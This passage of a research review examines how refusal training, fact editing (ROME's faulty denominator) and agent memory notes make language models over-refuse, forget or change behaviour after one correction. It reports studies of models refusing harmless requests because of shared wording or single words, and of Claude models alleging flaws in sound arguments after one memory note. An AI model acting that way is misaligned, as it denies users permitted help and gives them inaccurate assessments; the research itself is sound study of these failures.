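The edit on crime raised refusals of health requests from 10% to 60%, while the edit on health raised them to 50%. The test has only about ten health requests, so that difference is a single answer, but refusals rose on every other topic too. The parts of the network that Kasliwal and colleagues had located for each topic also overlapped. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly three quarters of the parts selected for one topic were also selected for another, compared with 20% expected by chance.

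This spread is not in itself an error, because the requests come from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that its designers intend models to refuse. The health category, for example, covers things like medical advice from an unqualified source. By that standard, the effect of the crime edit spread to other requests that also warranted refusal. The aversion would be overbroad only if it reached requests that did not warrant refusal, and on harmless prompts the crime edit raised refusals only from 0.4% to 2.8%.

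That last figure is low partly because Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of each edit to keep refusals of harmless prompts under 10%, or under 15% for health and legal topics. Opinions also differ about what an assistant should refuse. A company that wants its assistant to discuss symptoms might well count the extra health refusals as mistakes, even if the test's designers did not.

Without such a limit, training on one topic can produce severe over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse only harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, the rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, false refusals rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. The researchers had built a set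 of about 40,000 harmful political prompts for this kind of training, so the result is evidence that the effects of training on one topic can spread widely, but not that a few examples are enough to cause this.

How far refusals spread to other requests depends heavily on what share of the targeted requests developers want the model to refuse. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered the language model Qwen3-Next-80B towards refusing questions about world politics and checked the effect on 100 general prompts. Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political questions. The researchers could raise this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on the general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When they aimed for 100%, the model also refused most of the general prompts.

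Steering ends when the developers switch it off, so this experiment is not evidence that an aversion lasts. But the pattern resembles what happened when Zhang and colleagues made their correction too strong. In both cases, a moderate push affected mainly the intended requests, and a stronger one affected nearly all requests. A company that responds to a scandal by demanding that its model never discuss politics again would be asking for the strongest kind of push, which does the most harm to the model's responses to other requests.

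Larger models may separate kinds of refusal better. García-Ferrero and colleagues also used steering to remove Qwen models' frequent refusals of questions about Chinese politics. In the model with 80 billion weights, these refusals fell from 92% to 24%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%. When the same method removed political refusals from two models with 4 billion weights, refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 99% to 55% in one and from 98% to 78% in the other. The researchers suspect that the small models represent all refusals in similar ways.

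The 99% came from the best of eight set-ups on the large model, and the other seven gave 81% to 92%, so size is probably only part of the explanation. Still, most measurements of spread come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so they may overstate how far refusal would spread in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### When refusal stays narrow

Refusal training sometimes hardly spreads to other requests. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. Some wrong answers had no basis in what the model knew about the subject, and their activations formed a distinct cluster. After training on questions of this kind, Llama declined 82% of new ones. Other wrong answers drew on things the model did associate with the subject, and their activations were scattered. After training on this second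 kind of question, Llama declined only 23.5% of the first kind. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), training models to decline questions about some classes of personal attributes did not carry over to other classes.

How a model first learned two tasks can affect whether training it to refuse one makes it refuse the other. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), using very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network saw strings of five symbols and had to infer from four solved examples whether to copy the first symbol or the last. Some networks practised both tasks equally often throughout pre-training, while others began with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mix.

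The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one of the tasks. A tenth of the fine-tuning examples showed normal answers to the other task, which the networks were meant to keep doing. The networks with balanced pre-training often refused that task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while those with imbalanced pre-training rarely did so at any point. The result was the same whichever task the networks were trained to refuse.

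To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues took networks that had not yet been trained to refuse and disabled the second layer's attention block, which passes information between positions in the text. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, so both tasks depended on the block. In the imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last. Fine-tuning then built the refusal into the components that a network already used for its tasks. In the balanced networks, both tasks used the same component, which explains why refusing one also disrupted the other.

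A second experiment used invented sentences about people's names, jobs and homes, governed by rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder". For some networks, the pre-training data contained a constant share of rule-breaking sentences. For others, it contained few at first and many later. After fine-tuning on only rule-following sentences, both groups almost never broke the rules in freely generated text. But prompts that targeted a particular rule produced more violations in the networks trained on the constant mix. This experiment involved no refusals, but it suggests that the order of pre-training data can affect how well later corrections work in more than one kind of task.

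These results may not apply to deployed models. The copying networks had only two layers, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect occurs in larger models that learn many tasks at once. Only 22 of the 100 balanced networks learned both copying tasks well enough to enter the main comparison, whereas all 100 imbalanced networks did. If the effect holds in larger models, harmful and harmless requests that a model learned to handle together will be harder to separate later. A model that learned about poisons and medicines from the same chemistry texts might then need many examples of both to refuse only the questions about poisons.

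Mistaken refusals were most common early in fine-tuning, and the examples of the task the model should still do probably helped to reduce them later. A quick correction after a single complaint might include no such examples and might stop while mistaken refusals are still common.

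## How harmless words and features become reasons to refuse

Developers who train a model to refuse a request know which part was harmful, but the training example doesn't include that information. It pairs the whole request with a refusal, so anything in the request could become a reason to refuse. When many features come before a bad outcome, a single example doesn't show which of them caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

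### One refusal, three possible lessons

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The request contains the phrase "Can you help me", asks for a video, and involves deception. Of these features, only the deception is a good reason to refuse.

Suppose a simple model gives each request a refusal score. The score starts at −3, a 5% chance of refusal, and each feature can add to it. A score of 3 means a 95% chance. If developers train the model on this one request until it refuses 95% of the time, the request's three features together must add 6 points. Each gradient step raises all three equally because all three are present, so each ends up adding 2. The table shows the effect on two harmless requests that share some of the wording.

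| Request | Features present | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you help me create a fake testimonial video? | Phrase, video, deception | 3 | 95% |
| Can you help me create a wedding video? | Phrase, video | 1 | 73% |
| Can you help me with my tax return? | Phrase | −1 | 27% |

Both harmless requests started at 5%. In this model, K in the influence formula is the number of features two requests share.

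Whether a second training example fixes this depends on which one the developers add. If they add the wedding video with a normal answer, the phrase and the video together must add nothing, so the deception accounts for all 6 points. The refusal rate for the tax request then also returns to 5%, although nobody trained on it. If they add the tax request instead, only the phrase's contribution drops to zero. The video and the deception add 3 points each, and the model still refuses the wedding video half the time.

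Robotics researchers have studied the same problem with real corrections. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people physically corrected a robot once during a task. A robot that learned indiscriminately from every correction picked up significant unintended lessons. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) offers a partial solution, in which the robot works out which feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only that one.

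Repeating an ambiguous correction doesn't make it clearer. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, wanted a robot arm to avoid a laptop next to a cup. They gave several learning systems varying numbers of corrections that moved the arm away, and every system learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they instead kept the arm's path fixed and moved only the laptop, one system learned a rule close to the intended one. The researchers generated these corrections themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

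A language model favors some features over others, unlike the simple model. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts containing examples in which two features predicted the right label equally well. The models strongly preferred some features, such as the sentiment of a text, over others, such as its punctuation. Instructions could often change a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. Similarly, the rats readily linked illness to a taste but not to a light. Such preferences make some wrong lessons less likely, though the preferred feature can also be the wrong one.

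### The same problem with penalties

Credit assignment is even harder with penalties on long tasks. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, every token in an attempt receives the same credit. Training therefore penalizes the good steps in a failed attempt as much as the mistake.

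*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how this affects an agent's tool use. Suppose six of ten attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 gives each token in a success a credit of 0.4 and each token in a failure a credit of −0.6. If successes contain 10 tool-related tokens per turn and failures contain 15, the tool tokens get 6 × 0.4 × 10 = 24 from the successes and −4 × 0.6 × 15 = −36 from the failures. The total is −12, so training discourages tool use even though most attempts succeeded.

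The sign of the total depends only on whether failures contain more tool tokens per turn than successes. They might contain more because the tool causes failures, or because an agent already stuck keeps trying the tool. Training treats both cases the same. In the paper's training runs, the total was negative in most batches. The effect built up over many penalised attempts in a laboratory.

### Refusal triggers

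Xue and colleagues tested whether the harmless parts of harmful requests, which they call refusal triggers, become reasons to refuse. To extract these triggers, they asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. They gave GPT-4o each rewritten request and tried again if it refused. For example, a training request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a trigger about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

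They also wrote three more versions of each trigger, each less similar to the original. The third version of the filing-cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Before refusal training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything declined 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them and 96% of the least similar versions. These rates are so close that they show almost nothing about the effect of similarity. A run that mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers was more informative, with the model declining 71% of the triggers, 64% of the second versions and 45% of the third.

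Xue and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the model's activations. They gave everyday requests from a collection called Koala to a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. For each request, they found the triggers with the most similar activations at the last token, from the fifteenth layer onwards. On average, the requests the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered.

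This fits the idea that similarity to a trigger causes refusal, but the refusal could instead be causing the similarity. The trained model refuses nearly all the triggers, and it prepares its answer in its later layers, so two requests may look alike there because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring the similarity before refusal training would help separate these explanations.

The remedy is to train the model on examples where the triggers get helpful answers. Xue and colleagues paired each of the 248 triggers with a helpful answer and trained on these pairs alongside the harmful requests and refusals. They compared this with the usual approach of adding about 22,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model refused harmless requests.

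| Harmless test requests | Before refusal training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Requests that sound dangerous (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

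The triggers worked much better with about a hundredth as many examples. But the model still refused more than before on every test, including over half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It also answered slightly more harmful requests, 8.0% in one test, compared with 1.4% after training with ordinary examples and 85.7% before any refusal training.

When the researchers replaced the triggers with their less similar versions, most of the benefit disappeared. Refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% with the second versions and to 60% with the third, which is no better than with the ordinary examples. As with the wedding video and the tax return, a harmless example helps most when it closely resembles the harmful one.

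Shared wording can't explain every result in the table. The model trained with ordinary examples refused almost all the school mathematics problems, which have very little in common with requests to steal documents. That looks more like a general shift towards refusing. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which may misclassify some answers.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

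Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that refusal training can push a model towards refusing harmless requests even when every label is correct. If so, developers may not be able to solve the problem just by adding the missing examples of harmless requests and labelling them correctly.

Their argument concerns the gap between two log probabilities for the same harmless request, that of a refusal and that of a helpful answer. A gradient step on harmful requests changes this gap by approximately

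η × (overlap with the gradient for refusing − overlap with the gradient for answering)

Here η is the step size, and each overlap is the dot product of two gradients, which is large when they point the same way. Both overlaps use the average gradient from the harmful requests. One pairs it with the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the harmless request, and the other with the gradient that would teach the model to answer it. If the overlap with refusing is larger, each step on harmful requests moves the model closer to refusing the harmless one.

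In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful requests were more similar to those from harmless requests that sound dangerous than to those from plainly ordinary requests. The gradients from harmful requests were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up, while those from harmless requests pointed in more varied directions. The low similarity between ordinary and harmful requests' gradients may be why Alpaca did so little to counteract refusal training in the trigger study.

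In two-dimensional plots of the model's activations, harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous formed visibly different groups at layer 13 of 32, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide differences, so the model may still have the information it needs to tell the groups apart.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, by contrast, the wrongly refused requests lay among other requests for the same task, such as translation. Each applied a harmless task to alarming text, for example translating a question about making chlorine gas.

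Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, has two parts. The first takes the updates from harmless requests that sound dangerous and removes their components along the ten main gradient directions of the harmful requests. The second uses a form of contrastive training to push the two groups' activations apart. They trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally complied with 26% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples raised this to 66%, and GOAL raised it to 77%, with no change in its score on a test of harmful requests.

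Most of the improvement in Llama thus came from having suitable examples, which supports the trigger study. Correct examples were not enough in Gemma-7B, however, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered compliance on the same test from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful requests unchanged, so it doesn't remove the pull that Chen and colleagues describe, and its success is only indirect evidence that this pull causes over-refusal.

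Both groups of researchers agree that harmless requests are most at risk of being refused when the model processes them much like harmful ones. Xue and colleagues think the model needs training data that separates the harm from its surroundings, but Chen and colleagues think the way training combines the examples also has to change.

### When a single word makes the difference

Some features that models learn to associate with refusal have almost no meaning. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. In one safety dataset, VLGuard, many of the unsafe requests began with "share", but none of the safe ones did. A LLaVA model trained on this dataset refused 4.5% of harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the requests to begin with "Share", as in "Share the drink type in the image", it refused 91.8%. The original LLaVA model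 refused 0.4% with either wording, so the safety training must have created the association.

Another dataset, SPA-VL, produced the same effect with a different word. Most of its questions began with "what", and training favoured cautious answers to them. A model trained on it with reinforcement learning refused about 39% of harmless questions as originally worded and 79% when they began with "what". The rate reached about 90% when the researchers tried several rewordings of each question. Some of the increase to 90% may come from giving the model more chances to refuse.

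"What" had no such link to refusal in VLGuard, where it opened more than 80% of the safe requests. This difference between the datasets is good evidence that models learn these associations from the data rather than from the meaning of the words. Adding noise to the images or blurring them barely changed the VLGuard results.

The researchers also tried unlearning, which here weakened the model's responses to harmful requests without using refusals as labels. After the change to "Share", the two models trained this way refused only 8% and 12% of harmless requests. But the better of the two usually answered harmful requests with irrelevant text, which many companies would not want in a product.

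Associations of this kind also affect behavior other than refusal. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines why the open model Tülu 3 adds "i hope it is correct" to answers to two-part mathematics questions. Models trained on data without the phrase never used it, and the number of training examples with and without it affected how often it appeared.

Text models are sensitive to single words too. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight open models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. When they replaced the word that seemed to contribute most to refusal, the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that seemed to contribute nothing changed the rate by at most 2 points. Other language models, not people, judged whether the synonyms preserved the meaning.

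The researchers ranked words by how strongly they pushed each model towards refusal, and the rankings partly overlapped, with 60 words in the top 1% for all eight models. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that words related to theft or insults contributed to mistaken refusals in several model families, while "sneak" stood out in Qwen and Gemma. Neither result shows that safety training caused the sensitivity. To test that, researchers would have to measure the effect of the same words at successive stages of training.

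### Warnings and plain facts

A lesson tied to particular words can also fail to apply where it should. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave agents seven document tasks in which the right decision was to stop because the document was under a litigation hold, a requirement to preserve it for a court case. In one version, the file carried a prominent warning that it was not to be used by anyone. In the other, the file plainly stated that the document was an exhibit in an active case and that its records field listed a hold.

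| Agent's model | Stopped after a warning | Stopped after plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

With just seven tasks, the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. In a second set of seven tasks, about publishing documents, DeepSeek showed no difference, GPT-5.4 still stopped more often after warnings, and Gemini stopped slightly less often. None of these differences was significant.

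The warning had a different tone from the plain facts, and it also told the agent directly not to proceed. An agent that knew nothing about litigation holds could obey that instruction without understanding why the facts mattered. Xiao notes that separating the effect of alarming words from that of an explicit instruction would require further rewordings.

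## What a model forgets when it is corrected

Training a model to refuse can also damage unrelated abilities. The weights that produce a refusal also help the model write code, recall dates and do arithmetic, and a gradient step on one example does nothing to preserve those abilities. If developers train on new examples alone for long enough, old abilities can decline sharply. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in early neural networks that learned one task after another.

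Forgetting usually follows long training on new data. In 2024, however, researchers found that changing a single fact could wreck a whole model.

### How one edited fact can wreck a model

Meng and colleagues published Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in 2022 as a method for changing one fact in a language model without retraining it. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text and did little better than guessing on three standard tests.

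ROME treats one weight matrix W in the network as a lookup table. The subject of a fact, such as "the United States", produces a vector k, called the key. Multiplying W by k gives another vector, the value, which later layers turn into an answer. To change the president, ROME finds a value v that leads to the new name, and then adds this to W:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is a fixed matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text, and it helps limit the effect on other facts. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the new matrix turns k into exactly v.

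The fault was in the published code. The key k is meant to be an average over several versions of the prompt, each preceded by different random text, so that the edit works in varied contexts. The code used this average in some places and the key from the bare prompt, k₀, in others, so the denominator became (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀. For most facts, the two keys are similar and the mismatch hardly matters. For a few, they differ so much that the denominator is almost zero, and dividing by it produces an enormous change.

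The same group measured this in GPT-2-XL in a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that wrecked the model and 9.60 for ordinary ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

The faulty formula still maps k₀ to exactly v, so the model can give the new answer to the bare prompt even when the edit ruins its other outputs. If the product in the denominator would normally be about 10 for another key but is 0.04 instead, the edit shifts that key's value by about 250 times the intended amount.

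In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject of nearly all the damaging edits was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier text to draw on, and its vectors differ from those of later tokens. When the researchers put random words in front of it, the difference disappeared. Llama and Mistral models avoid this because their software adds a special token before every input, but they also collapsed when the researchers removed that token. Llama 2 had 21 other damaging cases among 21,919 facts, all with subjects ending in a full stop, and nobody has explained them.

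Two groups independently repaired ROME in 2024 by using one kind of key throughout. Yang and colleagues tracked the damage with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. GPT-2-XL started at 69, which means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 69 equally likely tokens. The worst edit raised this to about 26,000 with the original code, but only to 71 with the repaired code. However, only 5% of these difficult edits produced the new fact with the repaired code, until the researchers also put random text in front of the test prompts.

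Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, repeated the test on GPT-2-XL with facts that earlier studies had not used. An edit that placed China in Antarctica raised perplexity fiftyfold. "China" is a single token and came first in the prompt. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, did no harm, and neither did an edit with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt. With the repaired code, the China edit left every measure in its normal range.

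These collapses therefore come largely from one method, rather than from learning from one example in general. An ordinary gradient step has no such denominator, and developers usually clip it. Strictly speaking, the damage is also reversible, since anyone who kept Δ can subtract it.

Repeated editing is a more general problem. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J with their repaired version of ROME, and performance declined gradually without a sudden collapse. When Yang and colleagues chose the most difficult facts, almost every combination of model and editing method collapsed within dozens of edits, although their tests used the original ROME. If a company patched its model after every complaint, the risk of damage would grow as the patches accumulated.

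### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that stops answering correctly may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it. The two cases look the same on a test, but correct answers are much easier to restore if the knowledge is still there.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented biographies to separate the two. They trained a model from scratch on details about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

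To test whether the knowledge was still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training. They retrained each copy once on questions about half of the original material, then tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested answers, so it could not have restored them to a model that had lost them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in the copy from the end of training. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. They think the early steps disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to the questions but left the knowledge itself almost intact.

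The researchers saw a similar pattern with refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally refused all the harmful requests in a safety test. After ten rounds of training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Ten rounds of training on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%, and a single refusal example had much the same effect in *Safety at One Shot*. Models can also quickly relearn material they were trained to forget.

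Changes in the lowest layers seem to hide much of what the model learned earlier. When Zheng and colleagues kept those layers fixed while teaching the new people, the model ended with 44% accuracy on the original people instead of 11%. This prevented only part of the loss, since replaying a fifth of the old examples resulted in 77% accuracy.

The biographies experiment shows that a sudden, severe drop in a model's performance is poor evidence of permanent damage. But it used thousands of ordinary examples and no penalties, so it doesn't show that one complaint could cause such a drop.

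### Why hidden answers sometimes return

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues worked out a mechanism that can hide old facts. They trained a small transformer on two groups of fictional people. For each kind of question, such as a person's home town, they split the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the transformer on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

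Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although the network never saw those people again. The steps are as follows:

- Questions about different people share most of their wording, so they produce similar vectors inside the network. A training step on a new person therefore moves the vectors for the old people too. This is the effect that K measures in the influence formula.
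- All the new answers lie in one half, so the movements add up to a common shift that favours that half. Answers from the other half lose out.
- The network rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each person. This helps training at first, when that part points to wrong answers for the new people. Once the network has learned the right ones, the shift gets in the way and training reduces it. The old answers can then reappear.
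- Smaller changes, different for each fact, keep building up. Training does not reverse them, and they cause the slow decline.

At the lowest point, the network recalled only 12% of the first group's facts, but for 86% of the group's facts it still ranked the correct answer above all the others in the same half. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the network's outputs, only the slow decline remained. There was no collapse when the new answers came from both halves.

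Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people with random employers and birthplaces, or real products and their manufacturers. They also tried using singular value decomposition to find and remove the largest component of the update to each weight matrix. The table shows recall with and without this edit.

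| New facts | Training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after the edit | New facts, as trained | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing, so the largest pattern must have accounted for much of the shift. The edit also removed part of what the model had just learned, but it worked better than stopping the training earlier. With real products, the edited model knew 66% of the new facts and recalled 79% of the old ones. When the unedited model had learned 66% of the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones.

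The model recovered old facts without any old data only when the new facts were arbitrary. An invented name doesn't help predict an employer, so the model has to learn each pairing separately, and the common shift eventually becomes a hindrance. With real products, the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, so the shift stays useful and training never removes it. This explanation is still tentative because the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

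If this finding holds for refusals, an overbroad aversion will not fade on its own. Refusal examples have even more in common than facts about products, because nearly the same answer is right for all of them. A general shift towards refusing would keep helping on those examples, so further training on them would not push the model to undo it. The model could still retain its helpful answers while refusing to give them. Palit and colleagues studied only facts, so these predictions still need testing.

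Their results also suggest that a single correction would hide much less. In a version of the small network closer to ordinary language models, recall of the first group fell to 53% when the researchers taught it facts about 500 new people, but stayed above 90% with only 125 or 250. Recall also dropped only slightly when they halved the learning rate.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

How much a model forgets also depends on whether developers show it answers to imitate or reward its own attempts. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, or an arithmetic game called Countdown. They measured accuracy on the other tasks and on mathematics and two safety tests. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning imitated answers written by a larger model, while those trained with reinforcement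 learning, using GRPO, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: average change elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
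| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Llama lost 38.5 points on other tasks after supervised training on general knowledge. With reinforcement learning it lost none and learned slightly more. Supervised training led to clearly better instruction following and slightly larger gains in Qwen's general knowledge, but it also caused more forgetting in both cases.

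*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether the penalties for wrong answers in reinforcement learning affect how much a model forgets. It compared four ways of teaching Qwen 2.5 3B to answer science questions, using either the model's own answers or answers from outside, each with and without penalties for wrong answers. The model forgot little when trained on its own answers and much more when trained on outside answers, and penalties made little difference in either case.

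The likely reason is that a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so rewarding the good ones changes it only slightly. Imitating someone else's text can change it much more. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after training, on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. For the small network, they also worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues agree that the source of the answers matters most, but in their experiments the KL divergence did not always predict forgetting.

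If a company's staff respond to a complaint by writing an ideal reply and training the model to imitate it, they are using outside text, which carries the greater risk to other abilities. Penalising the reply that the user complained about uses the model's own output, but that output has to be recent. Chen and colleagues still saw severe forgetting when they trained a model on correct answers it had written before training began. They saw little or none when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. If a complaint waits months for the next release, the reply comes from an older model, but it is nearly current when the update cycle is as short as that of Cursor's Tab.

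These experiments used many examples with clear right answers. Other work has found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it preserved more of Qwen 2.5 3B's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but they forgot more when the researchers switched to supervised training.

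Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting, though. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained this way still forgot when they learned a difficult series of visual tasks. Answers that earned the same reward differed widely in how far they departed from the earlier model's behaviour, and larger departures were associated with more forgetting. A reward based only on whether an answer is correct does not penalize these larger departures.

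## One bad experience written into an agent's memory

A note that an agent writes to memory during one conversation can change how it behaves in the next, without any change to its weights.

### How agents write and load notes

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's memory usually works. The system extracts information from past conversations, stores it, retrieves the entries that seem related to a new request, and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The model processes a retrieved note as more input, much as if the user had typed it again.

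A memory in a model's input can strongly affect its answers even where it should have no effect. Xiang and colleagues put a user's mistaken memory, such as a recollection from school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, in front of factual questions. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Some products load notes without searching for relevant ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes from the user's corrections and preferences, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic once encouraged users to save notes by hand, but Claude now saves relevant ones automatically, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

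Developers often want agents to generalise from a single case. In its memory prompt, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes each correction as "a chance to improve permanently" and asks the agent to look for the principle behind it, not just the specific mistake. LangChain also asks the agent not to save one-time requests, and to trust the user and verified evidence over its notes when they conflict.

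A note in an agent's memory can act at full strength because it isn't averaged with other events, as a complaint in a training batch would be. If a user complains once and then has 500 pleasant conversations, the model reads the same note before the last conversation as before the first, unless someone or something has edited the file. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way and make temporary failures persistent. But that paper is a perspective piece, and Anthropic points out that Claude treats its notes as context, not as enforced settings. Experiments are needed to show how much one note changes a model's behavior.

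### A complaint about lenient feedback

Liang and colleagues, at Princeton University and Anthropic, ran the most direct test of a single complaint. They scripted ten messages about setbacks caused by lenient feedback, including one about a failed exam. They gave five Claude models a memory tool and a general reminder to keep a note about the user. Each model wrote ten notes, every one based on a single conversation.

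In fresh sessions, the models then commented on 40 sound arguments, with or without one of these notes. In two other checks, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 had each found no fallacies in these arguments. With the same prompt, they found fallacies in 37 and 36 of 40 faulty arguments, respectively. The researchers counted a comment only if it alleged a flaw, not if it merely raised doubts.

Without a note, no model alleged flaws in more than 4% of the arguments. With a note, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6's rate also rose sharply, but remained lower than the other four.

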